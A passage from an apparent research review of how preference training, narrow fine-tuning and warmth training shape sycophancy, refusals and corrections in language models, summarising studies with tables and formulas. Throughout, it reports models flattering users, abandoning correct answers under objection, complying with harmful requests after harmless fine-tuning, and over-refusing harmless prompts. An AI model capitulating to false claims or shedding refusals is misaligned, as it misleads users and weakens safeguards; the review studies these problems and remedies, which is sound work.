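Yao and colleagues' test is the better guide to capitulation in the strict sense, but their account of claims in the prompt is less secure. Their base models, being less firm, followed suggestions in the prompt more often than the chat models did. By contrast, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that base models generally give in much less than chat models to misleading cues, including casual hints.

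### Preference pairs can push either way

Averages over several models can hide what preference training does to any one of them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions it could answer correctly, then disputed its answers with 11 different objections. The model abandoned correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

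The researchers traced most of the increase to how the developers had produced about half of the preference pairs. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred reply, and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected reply. The large model writes better answers, but it also capitulated 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone gave a capitulation rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that DPO favoured the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

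The pairs contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. OLMo 3 had apparently learned a general difference between the two writers, including how readily they gave way.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. DPO implicitly gives a reply *y* the reward

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

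where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β sets the strength of the update. If one model writes all the preferred replies and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between the two writers' probabilities for *y*. Blank and colleagues approximated this by log(*s*₊/*s*₋), where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the capitulation rates of the preferred and rejected writers. For the Qwen pair it is log 22.5, or about 3.1. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of writers, this one number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in capitulation.

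Plain SFT on the preferred replies raised the capitulation rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between preferred and rejected replies mattered more than the preferred replies themselves. Tülu 3 capitulated slightly less after DPO than before. Its developers drew replies from a wider pool of models and had GPT-4 judge them. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs from the two Qwen models, its capitulation rate more than doubled.

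Preference training can therefore teach a model to stand by its answers, though the method behind the 0.6% result is hardly one to copy, since it favoured a far weaker model's replies. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller increase of 3.3 points for OLMo 3, which averages changes in opposite directions. DPO raised the rate on maths questions from 46.9% to 53.5% and lowered it on medical questions from 86.7% to 82.2%.

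The capacity for sycophancy existed before DPO. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompted successive versions of the OLMo 3 base model to write about a character who agrees with people whether or not they are right, and about one who does the opposite. Contrasting the two gave a usable direction for sycophancy within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding that direction to the finished chat model still made it more sycophantic.

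This shows that a base model can portray a flatterer, but not that it flatters users by default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that steering towards sycophancy worked less well after DPO, yet Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 began to capitulate more at that same stage. How well a model resists artificial changes to its activations is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists a user.

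### Where each form of pushback comes from

Refusals fit the late-addition account best. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, while the SFT version and every later one refused nearly all of them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes extracting a refusal direction from the Llama 3.1 base model. Adding it to the activations of an SFT version made that version refuse 85% of inputs. Pretraining seems to supply the refusal pattern, and SFT makes it the usual response to a harmful request.

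Preference training contributes less to refusals than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, and sometimes removes them. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), adding about 2,000 refusals to the SFT data raised the refusal rate for one category of question from 12% to 67%. Adding about as many to the DPO data gave a rate of only 22%, even though the DPO dataset was less than a third the size of the SFT dataset. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the refusal rate that SFT had produced by 7 to 9 points.

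*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that DPO reduced a Hausa model's wrongful refusals to 11% of harmless prompts, while the model still refused every harmful one. DPO is less predictable when a model should decline because it lacks evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), models trained with DPO declined between 31% and 89% of questions that an image could not settle, depending on the model.

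Premise corrections are different because base models make few of them. On the nearest measure, ELEPHANT's framing score, Yang and colleagues' base models accepted the user's framing in 91% to 94% of coherent replies to advice questions. After SFT, the models accepted it in 90% to 96%, compared with 63% for people. Neither pretraining nor SFT had taught the models to correct premises often, so later training had little of this behavior to remove.

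Preference training taught OLMo 3 to disagree somewhat. On posts by people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, DPO reduced how often the model accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%, but increased how often it offered the poster validation from 74.0% to 87.6%. The other two model families showed no comparable drop in acceptance.

The closest evidence on hedging is ELEPHANT's indirectness score, which also includes vague suggestions. The share of coherent replies rated indirect rose from 37–59% in base models to about 90% after SFT. Preference training changed this share little on general advice, but raised it by 16 to 18 percentage points in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 on posts by people in the wrong. None of these comparisons measures caveats separately, so it is unknown which training stage introduces disclaimers.

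There is almost as little evidence on counterarguments. In the opinion test, among replies that took a side, base models disagreed with the user about 28% of the time and the finished models 6% to 8% of the time. Later training had apparently reduced disagreement. Because the test discards replies that reach no clear position, it cannot show how often a model volunteers an objection while helping with something else, as the writer's original model did.

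| Form of pushback | In base models | Effect of later training | Could narrow fine-tuning remove it as a late addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Rare | SFT makes it routine | Yes |
| Hedge | Fairly common, on a rough measure | SFT makes it much more common | Probably in part |
| Caveat | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Premise correction | Rare | Little change, apart from OLMo 3's DPO | Only where a later stage taught it |
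| Counterargument | Uncommon against a stated opinion | Less common | Probably not |
| Answer held under a bare objection | Usual | Less usual | No |

Even if a form of pushback was not added late in training, further training can remove it by teaching the model to agree or stay silent. Post-training also helps a model keep its answers. Yao and colleagues found that it increases the model's lead for its preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. Fine-tuning that undid this increase would make the model easier to sway with a suggestion.

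The late-addition account also predicts that if narrow fine-tuning simply returned a chat model to its base state, the model would refuse less and give less indirect advice, but would stand by its answers more often when a user merely asked, "Are you sure?" If a fine-tuned model backs down at that question more often than the original chat model did, it must have changed in some other way.

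## When do refusals survive fine-tuning on harmless data?

Refusals are the best-measured form of pushback, because researchers can send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. Fine-tuning on harmless data usually makes a model refuse less often. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to a near-total loss of refusals, but some harmless data leave refusals intact or even strengthen them.

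### Ordinary instruction data

Qi and colleagues established the basic result in 2023 with two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each trained model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5.

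| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Most refusals survived, but in both models they weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

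The problem also occurs in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly substantially raised harmfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 chat models.

Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of tasks, so they are only a rough guide to narrow fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which used narrower data, describes weaker refusals in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or code. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that training on school maths alone substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, though less than harmful data did. Maths problems have nothing to do with harm, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of its effect on refusals.

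### Which harmless data do most damage

Some harmless examples seem to weaken refusals far more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) ranked harmless examples by how closely their effect on a model's weights resembled that of harmful ones. After training on the 100 highest-ranked examples, the model gave harmful answers to over 70% of test requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists, bullet points and maths questions.

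Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied a similar ranking to all 939,343 examples in the SFT data for Tülu 3, one of the open models whose training stages Yang and colleagues compared. The examples that most resembled unsafe replies included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems, and direct answers to coding tasks. Yang and colleagues' search for sycophantic training data also ranked maths word problems highest in two model families. Both rankings may reflect a shared format, such as an assistant that starts the task right away, rather than anything about arithmetic.

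Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that leaving out a few unusual examples would not protect refusals. They ranked harmless examples by how unusual they were, then trained models on 100 from the top, 100 from the bottom, or 100 chosen at random. All three sets weakened refusals to a comparable degree. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from nearly zero to 85.7%. Accuracy on a comparable test of science knowledge fell by only about 10%, so the models had not simply become worse at everything.

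That collapse is much larger than the 13% that He and colleagues found for random examples, possibly because the models differed. Guo and colleagues ran their detailed analysis on a model that had learned to refuse from a research dataset, and such refusals may be more fragile than those of a commercial chat model. Both groups found that some examples can make the loss worse, but only He and colleagues' result suggests that avoiding them offers much protection.

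### Warm replies and sceptical users

The way people talk to each other in the training data matters as well. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on emotional conversations. Their first experiment used 1,431 examples from each of four collections:

- EmpatheticDialogues, which contains conversations about people's feelings
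- ESConv, which contains emotional-support conversations
- a collection processed in the manner of earlier work on empathy and toxic language
- conversations from PersonaFuse in which the user is low in agreeableness, meaning sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure

The researchers then sent each model 300 harmful prompts, 30 in each of ten categories. The table shows the percentage with which it complied.

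| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| ESConv | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Processed empathy data | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| Sceptical users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues nearly doubled compliance in Qwen and raised it by more than 20 points in Mistral and SmolLM3. Compliance fell slightly in Llama, but this is weak evidence that the data are safe, because Llama complied with 283 of the 300 prompts before any fine-tuning and had only 17 refusals to lose. Llama may have been a base model, since the paper lists it without the "Instruct" label that Meta gives its chat versions and attributes its high initial compliance to "minimal pre-existing safety alignment".

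The Mistral results are also limited evidence of how well fine-tuning preserves refusals, because the model already complied with many harmful prompts beforehand. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the same Mistral chat model, as released, complied with about 70% of the harmful prompts in a different test.

The conversations with sceptical users lowered compliance in all four models. The drop was only 12 out of 300 prompts in Qwen and 7 out of 300 in SmolLM3, so it is safer to say that these data preserved refusals than improved them.

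The first experiment could not show whether the users' words or the assistant's replies were responsible. For the second, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite a single collection of real ChatGPT conversations in three ways. One version made the assistant's replies warmer. Another made the users sceptical and left the replies unchanged. The paired version combined sceptical users with warm replies that calmed the conversation. Each version had just over 3,000 examples.

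| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 60.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 |
| Warm replies | 49.0 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Sceptical users only | 35.7 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Sceptical users, warm and calming replies | 41.3 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 27.7 |

Fine-tuning on warm replies raised compliance by 9 points in Qwen and 14 in SmolLM3, while the paired version stayed within 1 and 4 points of their starting rates. Using sceptical users alone did even better in three of the four models, but left two models sounding colder than before fine-tuning. Adding the calming replies made all four warmer than they were originally.

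Cheung and Yang argue that ordinary warm conversations rarely show an assistant being kind while staying firm, so a model trained on them learns warmth and compliance together. Researchers at Oxford trained models to sound warm and found that the models' refusals did not change, which suggests that warmth need not weaken refusals.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers chose low agreeableness after testing ten personality subsets on Llama with the same harmful prompts they used in the main experiments. They acknowledge that this is circular and rely on the other three models instead. But in the second experiment, Llama was the only model in which the paired version beat plain warmth on these prompts by a statistically significant margin after correction. SmolLM3 also showed a significant advantage on another set of 265 prompts, which is better independent support.

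The paired version also taught more than a conversational style, because GPT-4o rewrote its conversations under instructions to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing. These instructions cannot explain the whole effect, because the version with sceptical users alone kept the original replies. The experiment did not include a control fine-tune on the conversations before rewriting, which would have shown how much the rewriting contributed.

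The scoring was also crude, counting a reply as compliance if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This would misclassify firm refusals in unusual words, as well as harmful replies that begin with a sympathetic "I'm sorry". In one of the paper's examples of success, the model claims not to understand a request about torture and offers to help once the user explains further. This reply withholds the instructions but hardly challenges the user.

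In a third experiment, which used mental-health conversations, Qwen's compliance rose from 51% to 74% after training on warm replies, but only to 66% after training on the paired version with sceptical users.

### Training a model to flatter

If sycophancy and refusal are closely linked, teaching a model to please its users should weaken its refusals, and limiting what it learns about pleasing them should protect those refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested both predictions on three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

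Before any fine-tuning, the two larger models already refused 87% and 89% of harmful requests. So refusals aren't always added late in training, though they were in the OLMo model discussed earlier. These are base models rather than finished chat models, so the experiment only approximates narrow fine-tuning of a chat model.

Wang and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 Alpaca examples. They tested it on 296 clearly harmful requests, first on their own and then, in separate conversations, with a short appeal to the model's loyalty or sympathy urging it to answer. A language model judged the replies, counting any usable help as compliance even if it came with a warning. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. The last row for each model shows results from a training method that limits the sycophancy the model acquires.

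| Model | Training | Refused without pressure | Refused under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B | Sycophantic replies | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B | Same replies, with injection | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | None | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B | Sycophantic replies | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B | Same replies, with injection | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B | None | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B | Sycophantic replies | 80.4 | 64.2 |
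| 35B | Same replies, with injection | 85.8 | 90.5 |

When prompts included appeals not to refuse, training on sycophantic replies cut refusals by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points, from the smallest of the three models to the largest. Without these appeals, refusals fell by 0, 8.8 and 8.4 points. Before training, all three models refused more often with the appeals than without them, perhaps because the appeals made a request look suspicious. After training, the appeals made the two larger models more likely to comply.

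Some of this loss may come from the Alpaca half of the data, since Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on Alpaca alone can weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues did not report a model trained only on Alpaca. But the loss was much larger under pressure, where a habit of pleasing the user should have the most effect, and this suggests that the sycophantic replies mattered.

#### How compensatory feature injection works

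The method in the last rows of the table is compensatory feature injection. It supplies some of the sycophancy from outside while the model trains, so that the weights have less of it to learn:

1. The model writes a sycophantic reply and an independent reply to each of 1,400 requests.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, breaks the activations for each reply into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one token.
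3. The researchers choose the feature whose activity is, on average, most increased in the sycophantic replies. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations, and they scale this one to length 1 and call it *v*.
4. They check that the direction affects behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it during writing made 88% of initially independent replies sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57% of initially sycophantic replies objective.
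5. They train the model on the sycophantic replies and Alpaca examples, adding β*v* to the activations at one layer wherever the model predicts a token of the reply. The number β sets the strength.
6. They stop adding β*v* after training and test the model with its new weights.

Adding the same direction while a model generates text makes the model more sycophantic, but adding it during training and then removing it makes the model less sycophantic. During training, the added direction already makes the sycophantic reply more probable, which leaves a smaller error for weight updates to correct.

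Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. Let *a* be the weights' own contribution to sycophancy, *a*₀ its starting value and *t* the value that best fits the training replies. Let *w* measure the pressure to fit those replies and ρ the resistance to changing the weights. Training then minimises

(*w*/2)(*a* + β − *t*)² + (ρ/2)(*a* − *a*₀)².

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives

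*a* = [*w*(*t* − β) + ρ*a*₀] / (*w* + ρ).

The injection lowers the sycophancy that ends up in the weights by *w*β/(*w* + ρ). If the two pressures, *w* and ρ, are equal, the reduction is half the amount injected. A negative β should have the opposite effect, and in the experiments a modest negative injection did leave the models more sycophantic. Very strong injections damaged the replies.

#### Why less sycophancy barely changed direct refusal

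Injection at a strength of 5 reduced the 35B model's sycophantic replies by 62%, from 345 to 131 out of 400. The model's refusals of harmful requests made without added pressure rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296.

This is partly because the model had few refusals to recover. It had refused 263 of these requests before sycophantic training, so the training had removed only about 26 refusals. Injection restored just five. In the 2B model, which had far more room to improve, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points at the same strength, but refusals also fell, by 7 points.

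A more general reason is that a plain harmful request states no opinion for a sycophantic model to endorse and makes no appeal for approval. A model can therefore stop praising bad plans without becoming more likely to decline a dangerous task. Consistent with this, negative injection made all three models much more sycophantic but had little consistent effect on their direct refusals.

Refusals recovered more clearly when the request included pressure to please the user. Injection restored 78 of the 82 refusals that the 35B model had lost under this pressure, and 43 of the 75 that the 9B model had lost. These results used stronger injections, of 30 and 80, and the researchers describe their revised recipes as exploratory.

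It is also unclear whether lower sycophancy caused the recovery. In the 2B model, direct refusals fell at a strength of 5 but rose from 124 to 224 at a strength of 10. Injecting random features sometimes improved direct refusal as much as injecting the sycophancy feature did. The pressure tests did not include random features, so some of the improvement there might also come from a general disturbance to training.

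### Remedies and what they preserve

The simplest remedy is to mix refusal examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 500 brought it to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues had more success repairing models after fine-tuning, and restored much of the lost behaviour with a few refusal examples.

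Such examples teach a model when to decline a request, but not when to correct a false claim or argue against a plan. They can also teach it to decline too often. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models associate refusal with harmless wording in the harmful training requests, and then refuse ordinary requests that use the same wording. Adding such examples to make a model more critical could therefore make it refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on Linux.

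Filtering the training data can help preserve refusals without adding examples of them. Reddy and colleagues removed the fifth of Tülu 3's data that most resembled unsafe replies. A standard automated attack succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest, and these models largely kept their other abilities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) likewise scores samples by how much they weaken safety. Both methods define damage by a model's response to harmful requests, so neither is designed to keep examples that teach the model to question a user's theory. Cheung and Yang's sceptical conversations are more promising for teaching this, but the experiments tested them with harmful prompts, not mistaken opinions.

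Other methods constrain the training itself. RefusalGuard preserves the internal patterns that produce refusals. When models were fine-tuned on school maths, it protected refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a method for code models that builds refusal into the training objective. Low-rank adapters also reduced the early loss of refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments, although the protection weakened as the training data grew. None of these results shows that a model keeps offering corrections or counterarguments.

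Consistency training comes closest to preserving disagreement more broadly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a prompt that a model handles well, such as a factual question, and added a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. One version of the method trains the model to give its original reply to the altered prompt. Another trains the model's internal activations to match wherever the two prompts have the same wording.

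The reply-based and activation-based versions both made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, and neither noticeably harmed general knowledge. In separate training runs on harmful requests, the reply-based version reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance with disguised requests on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Its average compliance over two benchmarks was 5.7%, compared with 38.1% for the activation-based version. However, the model answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful after reply-based training, compared with 88.3% after activation-based training.

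The method can only extend good behaviour the model already shows. If a model never volunteers an objection to a neutral description of a plan, training it to respond the same way when the user loves the plan won't make it object. Irpan and colleagues worked on finished models and did not combine the method with narrow fine-tuning. Someone combining the two could take the target replies from the original model, before its pushback weakened, but whether this would preserve objections is untested.

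Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, trained models to keep correct answers when users object, rather than to refuse requests. Their method, Pressure-Tune, uses SFT on invented conversations in which a user insists on a wrong answer and the assistant explains why it is wrong. The trained models resisted wrong suggestions better on science questions and still responded to valid corrections.

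| Remedy | Refusals | Other pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusal examples | Partly preserved | No evidence |
| Removing damaging samples | Better preserved, though results conflict | No evidence |
| Sceptical users with calming replies | Often preserved | No direct evidence |
| Compensatory feature injection | Inconsistent, but better under pressure | Less flattery and validation |
| Consistency training | Much stronger, with some excess refusals | Less adoption of users' wrong answers |
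| Pressure-Tune | No evidence | More answers held under objection |

### Compliance is not endorsement

A fine-tuned model that stops refusing a request does not necessarily endorse it. Wang and colleagues count a reply that provides harmful help as compliance even if it includes a statement that the request is harmful.

The model may also still detect the harm internally. Guo and colleagues examined a model at each layer as it began to answer harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and reached a higher level. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights, so the model evidently still had much of what it needed to refuse.

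If a fine-tuned model now writes the parent's forged doctor's note, that doesn't mean it agrees that exams measure nothing, and it might still point out that Einstein was good at maths. A model may also refuse to forge the note but accept the story that Einstein was bad at maths. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, declined 60% of Cheung and Yang's harmful prompts, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it abandoned 98% of its correct answers to school science questions when a user suggested a wrong one.

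## What happens to corrections when a model is trained to sound warm?

A model can stop correcting people even though it still refuses harmful requests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five chat models to sound warmer. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but they gave more wrong answers, especially to users who were sad or mistaken. This study has the best controls of any on narrow fine-tuning and corrections, but it leaves open how much of the increase in wrong answers came from warmth, and whether the models had begun to agree with users or had only stopped correcting them.

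### The training and the tests

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They drew equally on six kinds of exchange: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, and everything else. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies as if the user's closest friend were speaking. They told it to preserve every fact and add little, but also to reassure users, validate their feelings and say "we". They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. The resulting data covered many subjects and were narrow only in style.

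They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o on these replies. They measured warmth by comparing how likely a reply's wording was after "My friend said" with how likely it was after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

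The tests had four sources, with 500 questions from each except Disinfo, which has 125:

- TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge
- TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions
- Disinfo, which covers conspiracy theories and other false stories
- MedQA, which contains medical exam questions, reworded here as questions about a relative

Each question came in several versions. Some added a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. Others added a false belief, such as "I told them I think the answer is London", or had the user reject the correct answer. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o graded each reply as correct or incorrect.

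### Errors when there is nothing to agree with

Training models to sound warm raised their error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. None of these averages reaches 10, so that range presumably describes the worse combinations of model, task and context.

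The gap between warm and original models averaged 6.8 points on questions where users expressed neither a false belief nor an emotion (a regression on the same questions gives 7.43). It grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, 11.9 when they expressed sadness, and 12.1 when they combined a false belief with an emotion. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.

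The 11-point figure is the whole difference between warm and original models when the user states a false belief, and most of that difference exists without one. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points across all questions without a stated belief and 11.0 across those with one. Only 3.4 of the 11 points therefore depend on the user having claimed something false. The researchers' headline claim that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs seems to count other errors too.

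Some of the gap is ordinary inaccuracy. When a user has expressed no view, a model's greater tendency to agree can't easily explain a wrong answer. A failure to disagree could explain some of these errors, because some Disinfo and TruthfulQA questions contain a misconception that a good reply would correct, but trivia questions usually contain nothing to dispute.

The results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table uses the preprint's results to show how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's.

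| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

After warm training, Llama-8B answered plain questions about as well as before and did worse only when the user added something, as we would expect if it had become more agreeable or less likely to correct the user. Mistral-Small was already much worse on plain questions, and adding a false belief did not make the drop larger. False beliefs affected GPT-4o, but sadness hardly did. Warm training evidently affected the models differently, even though all five learned from the same replies.

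The extra errors after a user states a false belief also don't prove that the warm models gave more weight to the user's opinion. Warm training may have reduced the models' firmness without increasing the push from the user's opinion, which would also help explain the extra mistakes on plain questions. Graded free-text replies can't distinguish lower firmness from greater push, because they don't show how close the model came to giving the other answer.

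### Ability, refusals and length

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks, starting with general ability and refusals. Warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths and a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The other four models still had the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions but used it less reliably in conversation.

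Refusals of harmful requests also remained largely intact, with the largest fall in Llama-70B, from 95.4% to 93.5%. Cheung and Yang found that training on warm, emotional conversations made most of their models comply with such requests more often, but one of the six kinds of conversation in the Oxford data consisted of replies with phrases such as "I can't". The Oxford researchers included it partly to avoid training refusals away by accident. They had no such category for corrections, so the choice of data, and not only warmth, may partly explain why corrections weakened more than refusals.

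Warm training did change another kind of refusal, declining to answer. The researchers searched replies for phrases such as "I am unable" and "as an AI", and excluded matching replies from scoring on every task except Disinfo, where declining counted as correct. On medical questions, Llama-70B produced 633 such replies out of 14,000 before warm training and 50 afterwards. Llama-8B went from 708 to 56. These two models had nearly stopped declining to answer medical questions, and the error rates don't include this loss of pushback. On all four tasks, Mistral-Small produced more matching replies after warm training, so the drop was not a general effect of warmth. A warm model may also say "I'm sorry, but" more often without refusing anything.

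The second check was whether shorter replies explained the extra errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate. After adjusting for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points, compared with 7.43 before the adjustment.

### Training on cold replies

For the third check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

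The cold fine-tune is a strong control in some respects. It used the same conversations as the warm one and, for the open models, the same training settings. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact it lost when making the replies warm should be missing from both sets. The control therefore shows that fine-tuning these three models on these conversations does not necessarily make them less accurate.

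Fine-tuning by itself may still have done harm that the comparison with cold training hides, because cold replies teach a model to answer directly, which could offset damage from the rest of the training. Llama-70B shows some sign of this, as its accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training. The training data were concise rewrites of old ChatGPT conversations, which are unlikely to have taught it much medicine or trivia. More probably, it began to give more direct answers using what it had already learned.

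*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds a better control, which uses the same conversations with their original replies. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, with the original replies in one version and warm replies in another. The table shows the models' percentage scores on tests drawn from the same four sources, where higher is better. The MASK column measures honesty under pressure on the questions that Ibrahim and colleagues call Disinfo.

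| Model | Training replies | TruthfulQA | MASK | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 74 | 50 | 66 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untouched | 65 | 34 | 64 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | 65 | 42 | 60 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82 | 31 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untouched | 73 | 63 | 49 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | 76 | 65 | 45 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 73 | 68 | 49 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Untouched | 70 | 42 | 35 | 58 |
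| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | 71 | 57 | 44 | 59 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered replies did about as much damage as fine-tuning on warm ones, and it did more in DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short factual questions. If that mismatch also affected the Oxford study, some of its 7.43-point effect would have appeared without training on warm replies.

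The two experiments are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, whereas the cold control used only large ones. They also scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice and required a matching answer on TriviaQA, which penalises paraphrase. Their result is also little evidence about agreement, because on their sycophancy test all three models already sided with the user's stated opinion more than 93% of the time before training, which left little room for an increase.

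The same study also tested a third version of the data, in which replies were direct or firm where that suited the question and warm where the user needed support. Models trained on this version scored 70, 68 and 72 on MASK, higher in every case than models trained on uniformly warm or untouched replies. Warmth seems to be one cause of the lost accuracy, but not the only one.

### Warmth by system prompt

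The fourth check tested Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o with the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, without fine-tuning. Accuracy sometimes fell, but less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. For a closer comparison, the table shows the average increase in errors for two of these models across all nine contexts, in percentage points, based on the preprint's figures. A negative number means fewer errors.

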